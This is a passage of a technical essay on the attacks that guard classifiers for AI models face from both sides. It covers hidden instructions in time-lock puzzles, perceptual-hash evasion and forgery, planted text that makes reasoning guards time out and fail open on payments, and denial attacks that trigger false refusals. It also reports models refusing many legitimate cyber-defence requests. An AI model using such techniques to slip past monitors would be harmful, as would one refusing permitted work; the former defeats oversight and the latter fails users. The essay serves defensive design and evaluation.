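Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove a limit on guards that run faster than the model they protect. For any sufficiently varied source of harmless prompts, there is some language model for which an attacker can write harmful prompts that the guard can't tell apart from the harmless ones. The proof assumes that cryptographic *time-lock puzzles* exist, which are quick to make but take a long time to solve, even with many computers working at once. The attacker hides the harmful instruction in a puzzle that the main model has enough time to solve but the guard doesn't.

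No threshold can help against such prompts, because a guard that blocks few harmless prompts must let nearly all of these harmful ones through. No threshold can help either when two attackers together shift the scores by the whole gap between the means.

Ball and colleagues concede that the models in their proof behave in a contrived way, so the theorem doesn't show that guards for today's models are failing. It also covers only guards that run much faster than the main model and can't access its internal workings. The theorem doesn't apply to a probe like the one in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which reads the main model's internal states after the model has done its computation. That is a reason to prefer guards with such access, though the probe could still miss what the model had uncovered.

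### Detectors that people already attack from both sides

Companies use *perceptual hashing* to recognise known illegal images. The software reduces each picture to a short string of bits, called a hash, so that similar pictures get similar hashes. It then looks for matches in a database. An evasion attacker alters an illegal picture so that it no longer matches. Another attacker, analogous to a denial attacker, makes a harmless picture match by altering it, which could get an innocent person investigated.

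In 2021 Apple announced NeuralHash, which was meant to find child sexual abuse material on people's devices before they uploaded it to iCloud. Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing*, extracted the system from a Mac and attacked it in both directions. They used dog photographs as a stand-in for the forbidden database and forged exact matches for about 90 percent of 10,000 unrelated pictures, often with hard-to-see changes. They also found that slight changes, including standard edits available in image software, could prevent a match.

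A looser matching rule would have hindered evasion and helped forgery. NeuralHash produces 96 bits, and two unrelated pictures would differ in about 48 of them if the bits were independent. If the system accepts up to $k$ differences as a match, an evasion attacker has to change $k + 1$ bits and a forger has to correct about $48 - k$. These add up to about 49 bits for any $k$, much as the two distances in the bell-shaped example added up to 4. Struppek and colleagues' forgeries succeeded at $k = 0$, the hardest setting for a forger.

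Later research hasn't settled the problem. *Perceptual Hash Inversion Attacks on Image-Based Sexual Abuse Removal Tools* (2024) lists successful attacks of both kinds on NeuralHash, Microsoft's PhotoDNA, and Facebook's PDQ. *Provenance Detection for AI-Generated Images* (2025) argues that adversarial training makes both attacks extremely difficult against its own hash, and that encrypting the database prevents forgery because attackers never learn which hashes to imitate. But *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026) lists both attacks as weaknesses of perceptual hashing and recommends that people check the matches when the stakes are high.

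Some newer defences address only evasion. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) presents DualShield, which strengthens existing hashes without retraining them. For most of the hashes tested, the share of unrelated images that matched stayed at or near zero. One hash already matched every unrelated pair at the tested setting, like a guard that blocks everything, and DualShield didn't change that. But like the tests of Anthropic's guards, this test covered only accidental false positives, so it doesn't show how many matches a forger could produce.

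*Property-Preserving Hashing for ℓ1-Distance Predicates* (2025) describes hashes that reliably preserve whether two images are within a set distance of each other. This removes errors that hashing introduces, but two pictures can be close by that measure and still show different things, so the guarantee has the limitation that Tramèr and colleagues described.

Text watermarks have the same two weaknesses. A watermark is a statistical pattern in a model's choice of words that lets its developer recognise the text later. Attackers can cause a false negative by removing the pattern, or a false positive by adding it to text the model didn't write. A watermark that survives editing is harder to remove, but it also lets an attacker change "safe" to "unsafe" in a genuine answer and have the result still look like the model's own work.

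Ball and colleagues connect watermarks to guards that rewrite suspicious prompts instead of blocking them. If a watermark survives a certain kind of edit, an attacker can use the same technique to hide instructions that survive rewriting by a guard that makes only edits of that kind. They note that no watermark yet has a complete proof of robustness.

### What a formal guarantee covers

Red-teaming can only show that particular attacks failed. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Red-Teaming*, tried to prove something about every point in a region of harmful requests. They trained three guards to detect toxic text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B. Each guard turns a request into a list of numbers $x$, and its last step computes a score from them:

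$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + b)$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned numbers, and $\sigma$ converts the result into a value between 0 and 1. The researchers drew a box around the points for known harmful requests, with lower limits $l_i$ and upper limits $u_i$. Because $\sigma$ always rises with its input, the lowest score in the box comes from the smallest possible value of each term:

$$z_{\min} = \sum_i \min(w_i l_i,\, w_i u_i) + b$$

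If $\sigma(z_{\min})$ is above the threshold, the guard blocks every point in the box. No guard passed this test at any threshold the researchers tried. One reason may be that the boxes included points that no real request would produce. Another is that some of the harmful requests used to draw the boxes scored far below the threshold.

The researchers then replaced the boxes with bell-shaped distributions fitted to the harmful points, and calculated what share of each distribution the guard would block. They did this at a balanced threshold and at a stricter one, low enough to catch all 100 harmful requests in their test set. The accuracy figures in the paper also imply how many of the 100 harmless test requests each guard blocked:

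| Guard | Threshold | Share of the harmful distribution blocked | Harmless test requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 59% |
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 (both) | 80% | 3% |

The stricter threshold greatly improved BERT's certificate, but only by moving the guard along its trade-off curve between missed harms and false refusals. A guard that blocked everything would get a perfect certificate, because the method examines only harmful regions and puts no limit on false refusals.

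The method could be extended to limit false refusals. For a box of harmless requests, the worst case is the highest score, which is found by taking the maximum of each term instead of the minimum. One threshold could then certify both boxes only if the highest harmless score were below the lowest harmful one. With the present harmful boxes, each of the three guards could meet this condition only if its harmless scores were exceptionally low, because known harmful requests scored as low as 0.002 to 0.07.

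Even a certificate for both boxes wouldn't cover an attack on the text, because the proof begins at the guard's last step, after the guard has converted the words into numbers. Disguised wording or a planted passage can move a request outside its box, where the certificate no longer applies. The percentages also depend on how well the fitted distributions match real requests. The Llama guard caught all 100 harmful test requests at a threshold where its certificate covered only 80 percent.

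### What a two-sided test would measure

Wang and colleagues propose a framework for evaluating guards that counts successful jailbreaks and ordinary requests the guard wrongly blocks. A two-sided test would add the share of harmless requests blocked when an attacker is trying to trigger refusals. It would also record how many undisguised harmful requests the guard misses, to separate the effect of the attack from the guard's normal errors.

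These figures all have to come from the same guard at the same threshold. Otherwise a developer could report the jailbreak rate at a strict setting and the refusal rate at a lenient one. Let $M(t)$ be the share of harmful requests that get through at threshold $t$ when attackers use their best permitted disguise, and let $B(t)$ be the share of harmless requests blocked when denial attackers use their best permitted changes. Plotting $1 - M(t)$ against $B(t)$ for several thresholds would give an ROC curve under attack. The attackers would need to prepare new attacks for each threshold, since an attack designed for one may be stronger than needed or slightly too weak for another.

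The denial attackers should have only the access that real attackers have. They might be able to edit one retrieved document, one tool's output or one prompt template, but not the user's question. The test should use questions that the attackers haven't seen, as Shi and colleagues did with their altered pictures. Testers could then look for a "universal" denial attack, a single planted text that makes the guard refuse most questions in a set. Anthropic's bounty programmes already pay for universal jailbreaks, and a similar reward for universal denial attacks would show how many hours it takes to find one.

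Tests should also score retries differently for the two attackers. For a jailbreaker, the test should record whether any of, say, ten attempts gets through. For an attacker trying to cause false refusals, it should record whether an honest user's question is still blocked after a few rewordings and, for an AI agent, whether a refusal stopped the whole task.

The test set should include pairs of requests that differ by a few words and deserve opposite verdicts. People would have to label these after any alteration, as in Tramèr and colleagues' experiment, because an attack can change what a request means. Testers would also need to report false positives separately for each subject, since an average can hide a rate like the 26 percent on hard chemistry questions.

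Establishing a very low refusal rate takes many trials. If a guard refuses none of $n$ randomly chosen questions containing a particular planted text, we can be 95 percent confident that the true refusal rate for that text is below $3/n$. Showing that it is below 0.05 percent, the rate *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports for ordinary traffic, would take about 6,000 questions with no refusals, and the result would apply only to that text.

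## What can an operator change besides one global threshold?

Most of the guards described so far apply the same threshold to everyone and either allow or block each request. An operator can also vary the threshold by user or source, add a third verdict, and choose what happens when the guard returns no verdict. Some of these changes hinder one kind of attacker without helping the other much, but most also give attackers something new to exploit.

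### Different thresholds for different people

*Spear phishing* is phishing aimed at chosen individuals. Laszka, Vorobeychik and Koutsoukos (2015), in *Optimal Personalized Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, let a company set a separate email filter threshold for each employee. If the filter misses a share $f_u$ of the malicious email sent to employee $u$, it wrongly blocks a share $FP(f_u)$ of that person's honest email. The attacker can target only a few employees without raising an alarm. If $A$ is the set of targets, the company loses

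$$\sum_{u \in A} f_u L_u + \sum_u \bigl[f_u N_u + FP(f_u)\, C_u\bigr]$$

Here $L_u$ is the expected damage from delivering a targeted email to employee $u$, $N_u$ is the damage from ordinary mass phishing, and $C_u$ is the loss from blocking honest email. $L_u$ depends partly on how easily the employee falls for phishing, which a company can measure by sending harmless test emails.

The attacker picks the employees with the highest $f_u L_u$. Laszka and colleagues prove that the best thresholds make this value the same for every employee, with two exceptions. Some employees are so valuable to attackers that their $f_u L_u$ stays above the common value even when their threshold is chosen on the assumption of an attack. Attacks on others can do so little damage that their $f_u L_u$ stays below it with the threshold suited to ordinary email.

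In the example with bell-shaped scores, suppose that an attack does ten times as much damage through an accountant as through an intern. With a threshold of 2, the filter misses 2.3 percent of attacks on the accountant. The intern's threshold can rise to about 3.25, where the filter misses 23 percent, before the intern becomes the better target. The filter then blocks only 0.06 percent of the intern's honest email instead of 2.3 percent, and an attacker who can target one person gains nothing. (Mass phishing, which this example ignores, would be a reason to keep the intern's threshold lower.)

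Laszka and colleagues tested their method on two real email collections with 31 simulated employees. It gave lower losses than either of two uniform thresholds, no matter how many people the attacker could target.

This model assumes that nobody tampers with honest email. If a saboteur could raise the scores of honest email by 1, the filter would block 15.9 percent of the accountant's honest email but only 1.2 percent of the intern's. Setting stricter thresholds for important staff therefore also makes them the best targets for a saboteur who wants to get honest email blocked.

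Organisations may also choose thresholds without consulting each other, as customers of cloud guards do. In *Multi-Defender Strategic Filtering Against Spear-Phishing Attacks*, Laszka, Lou and Vorobeychik (2016) found that when users choose thresholds independently, a Nash equilibrium always exists and is the best outcome for the group as a whole. At equilibrium, then, users don't set overly strict thresholds to push attackers towards other users. The attackers in this model also only want email to get through.

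#### Attackers who keep trying

*Optimizing Personalized Email Filtering Thresholds to Mitigate Sequential Spear Phishing Attacks* (Zhao, An and Kiekintveld, 2016) models an attacker who learns from each attempt. The attacker wants a credential worth $L$, such as a password, that several employees may have access to. Each email to employee $u$ costs the attacker $c_u$ and gets past the filter with probability $x_u$. The employee then falls for it with probability $a_u$ and has access to the credential with probability $k_u$. If the filter stops an email, the attacker can send another.

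Attacking an employee is worthwhile only if

$$x_u\, a_u\, k_u\, L > c_u$$

If $\Gamma$ is the set of employees worth attacking, the attacker gets the credential with probability

$$1 - \prod_{u \in \Gamma} (1 - a_u k_u)$$

The filter's miss rate, $x_u$, doesn't appear in the second formula, because the attacker keeps sending emails until one gets through. The filter can reduce this risk only by making an employee not worth attacking.

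Suppose the credential is worth 12, each email costs 0.6, and an employee falls for phishing 40 percent of the time and has a 50 percent chance of having access. The filter deters attacks if it misses at most 25 percent of them. Above that rate, the risk from this employee is 20 percent whether the filter misses 30 percent of attacks or 90 percent. For each employee, the company should therefore either set a threshold strict enough to deter attacks or choose one based only on ordinary email.

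In simulations, the thresholds from Laszka and colleagues' method did worse against this attacker than the best uniform threshold when the chance of a spear-phishing campaign exceeded 50 percent. Zhao and colleagues conclude that predicting the attacker's behaviour may matter more than personalising thresholds. Their own thresholds outperformed both, even when estimates of attack costs or of employees' susceptibility were wrong by up to 10 percent.

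Jailbreakers often pay almost nothing per attempt, so a guard would have to miss almost no attacks to deter them. Raising the price of an attempt may be easier. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the company charges for some requests that its guards refuse before the model produces any output, "to disrupt coordinated attacks on our safeguards". The charge applies to refusals about biology, the development of advanced AI models, and attempts to extract the model's reasoning, the categories where the company says its false positive rates are lowest. One refused request costs little, so the charge probably hinders scripts that send thousands of variations more than someone with one good jailbreak. It also slightly helps denial attackers, because a user whose documents contain planted text may have to pay for the refusals it triggers.

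On a chat service, the user may be the attacker rather than the target, so it makes more sense to base thresholds on trust than on vulnerability. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, the company is adding "account trust signals" to its safeguards to reduce false positives. These signals help honest users with a long record, but they also give attackers a reason to steal or buy those users' accounts.

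### Text from the user and text from elsewhere

The phishing games resemble prompt injection more than jailbreaking, because the message comes from a stranger and the person receiving it is honest. By the same reasoning, an operator could scan web pages more strictly for an AI agent that can make payments than for one that only summarises news.

An operator can also treat the user's words and fetched text differently within one request. Anthropic warns that its guards may block a request because of text the user didn't type, such as a search result or a file. If the guard scored each source separately, the operator could drop a flagged web page and let the model answer from the remaining sources.

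In the earlier example, planted text raised some honest users' scores by 3 points, and a guard with a threshold of 2 blocked 84 percent of their requests. If the guard scored the users' own words separately, it would refuse only the usual 2.3 percent. The user would usually lose one document to the planted text instead of the whole answer. Separate scoring limits how far a denial attacker can move the score that decides a refusal, which changing the threshold cannot do.

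Evasion attackers could respond by putting the harmful part of a request in a file and typing only a harmless question. The operator can counter this by treating uploaded files as the user's own words, at least when the user asks the model to follow instructions in them. Checking the model's reply as well would catch some of the remaining cases. But honest users also upload files that strangers wrote, so a denial attacker can still use those files to trigger false refusals.

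Dropping flagged documents also gives attackers a new way to suppress information. A restaurant owner could post a comment that makes the guard drop a whole page of bad reviews, and malware authors could use the same method to keep a file out of an inspection. The system should therefore tell the user what it left out. If the user asked for a summary of the flagged page, dropping it amounts to a refusal.

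### A verdict between allow and block

A guard can also send doubtful requests to a human reviewer, ask for identification, or offer a limited answer. Suppose this third option costs $c$ each time and leads to the right decision. If a request is harmful with probability $p$, allowing it costs $p\,C_{FN}$ on average and blocking it costs $(1-p)\,C_{FP}$. The third option is cheapest when

$$\frac{c}{C_{FN}} < p < 1 - \frac{c}{C_{FP}}$$

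If an operator assigns a loss of 100 to a miss, 1 to a false positive and 0.2 to a review, the guard should review requests whose chance of being harmful is between 0.2 and 80 percent. If it could only allow or block, it would block everything above about 1 percent. Review therefore keeps many harmless requests from being blocked, but it delays some that the guard would otherwise have allowed.

#### How people adapt to it

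*When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) analyses a Stackelberg game in which the operator announces when it will abstain (decline to decide), and people who want approval then choose whether to disguise themselves. The best abstention rule never increases the operator's loss, because the operator could always choose never to abstain. This guarantee doesn't cover a badly chosen rule.

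In their main example, applicants' true scores are spread evenly from −2 to 2, and those above 0 are qualified. Applicants can inflate the score the classifier sees, but larger increases take more effort. Let $K$ be the largest increase they would make to get approved. If the classifier approves everyone who appears to score at least 0, it approves every unqualified applicant whose true score is within $K$ of 0. When $K$ is 1, these applicants make up a quarter of the total.

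Now suppose the classifier abstains whenever the apparent score is within 1 of zero, and an abstention adds 0.3 times as much loss as a wrong decision. No unqualified applicant gains by inflating a score to 1, so none tries. The operator's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.075. But half of the qualified applicants have true scores below 1 and now have to inflate their scores to get approved, and the operator's loss doesn't include that effort.

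Abstention deters disguise only if disguise is difficult but still worthwhile for some people. If it is very difficult, hardly anyone uses it even without abstention. If it is so easy that $K$ exceeds 4, every applicant can reach any score that the classifier approves. Abstention then doesn't reduce the operator's loss, and may lead unqualified applicants to inflate their scores even more. For $K$ between 2 and 4, fewer unqualified applicants use disguise, but those who do have to change their scores more, so the total amount of disguise can rise or fall.

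Jailbreakers who can reword a request without weakening it are like applicants with a very large $K$, so abstention would deter few of them. Alkarmi and colleagues also assume that people gain nothing when the classifier abstains. That assumption fits an identity check, which an attacker may be unwilling to take, better than it fits a partial answer, which the attacker also receives.

#### Weaker models as a fallback

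When Anthropic's guards flag a request to its model Fable 5.2, the system often passes it to an older, less capable model. Anthropic sends flagged requests about biology, chemistry and AI development to Opus 5, and those about offensive cybersecurity to Opus 4.8. It blocks attempts to extract the model's reasoning outright. Anthropic's apps switch models automatically and notify the user, but developers who use the API have to set up the fallback themselves.

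A fallback reduces the loss from each false positive, which justifies a stricter threshold. In the example with bell-shaped scores and equal weighted losses, the best threshold is 2, and each error rate is 2.3 percent. Suppose an answer from the weaker model cuts the loss from a false positive to a tenth. The best threshold then falls to about 1.42, where the guard misses 0.5 percent of harmful requests and diverts 7.7 percent of harmless ones. The expected loss drops by almost three quarters.

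Denial attacks also do much less total harm to honest users. If attackers raise harmless scores by 1, the guard now diverts 34 percent of harmless requests, compared with the 15.9 percent it would refuse at a threshold of 2, but each diversion does only a tenth of the harm of a refusal.

These calculations assume that the weaker model's answers are useless to a jailbreaker and nearly as good as the stronger model's for everyone else, but neither assumption holds for every request. A professional biologist may need abilities that the weaker model lacks, and Anthropic doesn't currently recommend its Fable models for professional biology research.

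A fallback could also help attackers who want to fool the main model. If planted text makes the system switch to an older model, that model may be easier to manipulate. In Anthropic's apps, a conversation stays on the weaker model until the user switches back, and the guard may then trigger another switch if the flagged text is still in the conversation.

The software developer Simon Willison recounted in June 2026 that Anthropic had planned to make its models less effective on some requests about AI development without telling the user. After many complaints, the company apologised and announced a visible fallback instead. Hidden degradation makes it harder for jailbreakers to learn whether an attempt worked. But honest users can't rephrase a question or report a mistake if they don't know the guard intervened, and a saboteur's attack could go unnoticed for longer.

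#### Verified access

Companies also relax their guards for people who prove who they are. Anthropic has verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Its *Real time cyber safeguards on Claude* describes three tiers of access for security professionals, who are interrupted less often once admitted. Applicants identify themselves and any organisation they work for, describe their work, and attest to their own security controls. People who apply as individuals can get only the Defense Access tier.

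OpenAI launched a similar programme with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) and now calls it Daybreak Access. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber common issues and troubleshooting* lists identity verification and hardware security keys among the things individual members should check. A verified account is valuable to an evasion attacker, and hardware keys make it much harder to steal.

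Verifying users gives the operator evidence from outside the request, which a jailbreaker can't forge by rewording. It therefore separates honest specialists from attackers better than any threshold on the text alone. But the guard still treats honest people who haven't applied, or don't qualify, like any other unverified users. Verified users may also remain exposed to denial attacks if planted text triggers a safeguard that the programme doesn't relax.

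#### Flooding the reviewers

Human review is vulnerable to both attackers. Suppose reviewers can handle 1,000 requests a day and normally receive 800. If attackers add 400, the backlog grows by 200 a day, and after five days each new request waits a day. A denial attacker can therefore delay honest users without causing any wrong verdicts. An evasion attacker may hope that tired reviewers will approve a harmful request to clear the queue.

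The formula for the review range has a fixed $c$, but a flood of requests raises $c$. The operator can limit how many reviews any account or source can trigger. If planted text in one document causes hundreds of flags, reviewers can judge the document once instead of reading every request that contains it. The queue can still fill up, and the operator then needs a rule for requests that nobody has reviewed.

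### When the guard returns no verdict

The same problem arises when a guard runs out of time before reaching a verdict. A system that then allows the request *fails open*, and one that blocks it *fails closed*. For those requests, failing open works like a threshold set above every score, and failing closed like one set below every score. An attacker who can prevent a verdict can therefore override the operator's threshold.

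*From Shield to Target* demonstrates such an attack on guards that write out their reasoning before they decide. The attacker plants text in a web page, code repository or other source that an AI agent may read. The text makes the guard continue its safety analysis for far longer than usual. The attacker doesn't need to know the guard's instructions or weights. The researchers developed their text using one openly available guard, and it also worked on models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, though these were small and some were old.

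Across eight models, the attack made the guards write 13 to 63 times as much as they did about harmless text of the same length. Six earlier attacks designed to slow down language models lengthened a guard's analysis by at most 20 percent.

The attack also slowed several kinds of complete agent system. Text in the introductory file of a software project raised the time a coding agent spent on safety checks from about 138 seconds per task to more than 59 minutes. The file stays in the project, so it could slow every later agent that reads it. In a system of several cooperating agents, the average delay was between 1.6 and 10.3 times the normal time, depending on where the text was. In the worst case, one check took more than 12 minutes, 148 times as long as usual. When agents shared a guard, one poisoned document reduced the whole system's throughput by 23.3 percent, and otherwise unaffected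 agents had to wait about two minutes.

#### Why a time limit isn't enough

An operator can stop a runaway analysis by limiting its time or length, but then has to decide what happens to the unfinished check. The researchers tested both rules on a web agent with ten shopping tasks and a limit of 30 seconds per check:

| Situation | Tasks completed | Checks that timed out |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 5 of 10 | 0 |
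| Attack, system fails open | 6 of 10 | 17 |
| Attack, system fails closed | 3 of 10 | 34 |

When the system failed open, the agent entered payment details and submitted an order even though 10 of the guard's checks on that task had timed out. When the system failed closed, it blocked 34 of the agent's 55 actions. The same planted text can therefore help an evasion attacker or a denial attacker, depending on whether the operator has the system fail open or closed. With only ten tasks, the difference between five and six completed means little, but the unreviewed payment shows the danger of failing open.

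Two other defences also failed. A filter for prompt injections gave the planted text a score below 0.001, so the text would have passed almost any threshold. More capable guards produced even longer analyses because they followed the planted structure more faithfully.

An operator can do better by applying different rules in different cases or adding another guard. *From Shield to Target* concludes that the attacker wins under either rule, which is true if the operator does neither.

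Choosing the rule by type of action would help, because the harm from a miss and the harm from a false positive both depend on what the agent is about to do. The system could fail open for scrolling down a page and fail closed for making a payment. A saboteur could still block payments but couldn't stop the agent from reading. An evasion attacker could get unreviewed actions through, but only ones that do little harm.

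A timeout is also a reason to suspect the text being checked. The web agent's guard normally took 1.28 seconds per step, so a check that reaches 30 seconds is very unusual. The system could drop the most recently fetched page and check the action again without it. As with a flagged document, it should tell the user what it left out.

The operator could also keep a simpler guard as a backup that computes a score without writing an analysis. Its computation grows with the length of the text but can't continue indefinitely. One guard in the experiments, ShieldAgent, had learned to give short answers and normally stopped by itself. The researchers made it write 18 times as much only by forcing it past that stopping point, which an outsider who can only plant text presumably couldn't do. An evasion attacker might still deliberately cause a timeout to make the simpler guard take over, so that guard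 needs its own, suitably strict threshold.

### Putting a cost on refusals

All of these choices depend on $C_{FP}$ and $C_{FN}$, which operators rarely know. Researchers have at least begun to measure how often refusals happen and whom they affect.

*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) breaks down by task the 2,390 requests from the cyber-defence competition studied in *Defensive Refusal Bias*. Models refused 12.2 percent of requests overall. They refused 43.8 percent of those about making systems more secure, 34.3 percent of those about analysing malware, 18.9 percent of those about responding to incidents and none of those about analysing logs. The main models made these refusals, not separate guards, but a guard that reacts to the same vocabulary would probably show a similar pattern.

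The overall rate implies about 292 refusals. If each delayed a student by ten minutes, the total delay would be about 49 hours. This estimate is easy to make and better than nothing, but it misses the most harmful cases. A ten-minute delay matters far more when an intruder is still inside the network than when someone is tidying up a configuration. An operator should therefore estimate the harm from refusals separately for each kind of task.

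The harm from false refusals also depends on what the operator would have done otherwise. Anthropic says that if it hadn't launched Fable 5 with very broad biology guards, it would have had to delay the model by weeks or months. Compared with a delay, the refusals did biologists little harm, because they wouldn't have had the model anyway. Once the model was available, the alternative was a more precise guard, so each unnecessary refusal did more harm.

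Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, propose rating requests in five ways. Their ratings correspond fairly well to the terms in the cost formula:

| Rating | What it helps to estimate |
|---|---|
| How much of an attack the model would carry out | Cost of a miss |
| How much harm that attack could do | Cost of a miss |
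| How much expertise the task requires | Both costs, since a difficult task gives attackers and defenders more help |
| How much the answer would improve security | Cost of a false positive |
| How often legitimate users make such requests | Share of these requests that are harmful |

For example, checking private code for common weaknesses contributes little to an attack. Writing programs that exploit those weaknesses contributes much more, and finding victims and running the programs against them completes most of the attack.

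The ratings are categories based on expert judgement, so an operator still has to turn them into numbers. Linder and colleagues let each organisation choose its own policy because organisations tolerate different amounts of risk. They also acknowledge that an attacker can split a task into requests that each receive a low rating.

The framework deliberately ignores the user's stated purpose. Linder and colleagues found that three leading models refused one request but answered another that asked for identical actions and differed only in its opening words. Ignoring such words makes cover stories useless to jailbreakers and could also help honest users. When Campbell's team removed claims of authorisation from refused requests, the refusal rate fell from 21.8 to 13.7 percent.

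Genuine authorisation still matters, because a hired tester and an intruder may make the same request. Campbell recommends that systems receive authorisation as a separate signal instead of looking for it in the prompt. Verified-access programmes provide roughly this kind of signal. The framework also needs information about who wrote each part of a request. Otherwise, a stranger's planted text would raise the rating of an honest user's question.

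### A procedure for operators

An operator can put these ideas into practice in four steps.

1. Measure both errors under attack, at the threshold and with the fallback rules that the system will really use. Count refusals, diversions to a weaker model, dropped documents and timeouts separately, because they cost users different amounts.

2. Report the error rates for the worst-affected groups as well as the average, with results for each subject, customer and source of text.

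3. Write down the assumed costs of a miss, a refusal, a diversion and a review, and let people outside the safety team challenge them. Then check them against the current threshold. If the ROC curve under attack has slope $m$ there, and a share $\pi$ of requests is harmful, the threshold is optimal only if

 $$\frac{C_{FN}}{C_{FP}} = \frac{1-\pi}{\pi m}$$

With one harmful request in a thousand and a slope of 2, the threshold is right only if a miss is about 500 times as bad as a false refusal. An operator who thinks a miss is only 50 times as bad has set the threshold too strictly.

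4. Watch for sudden rises in refusals within each group. Suppose a guard normally refuses 2.3 percent of harmless requests, and one customer's staff send 200 a day. They would normally get four or five refusals, so 20 in a day would be a clear warning. Among 100,000 requests from all customers, the extra 15 would disappear in the ordinary daily variation of about 47. When a rise occurs, look first for text that the refused requests share and the users didn't write. If there is some, removing it or blocking its source restores service without letting more jailbreaks through.
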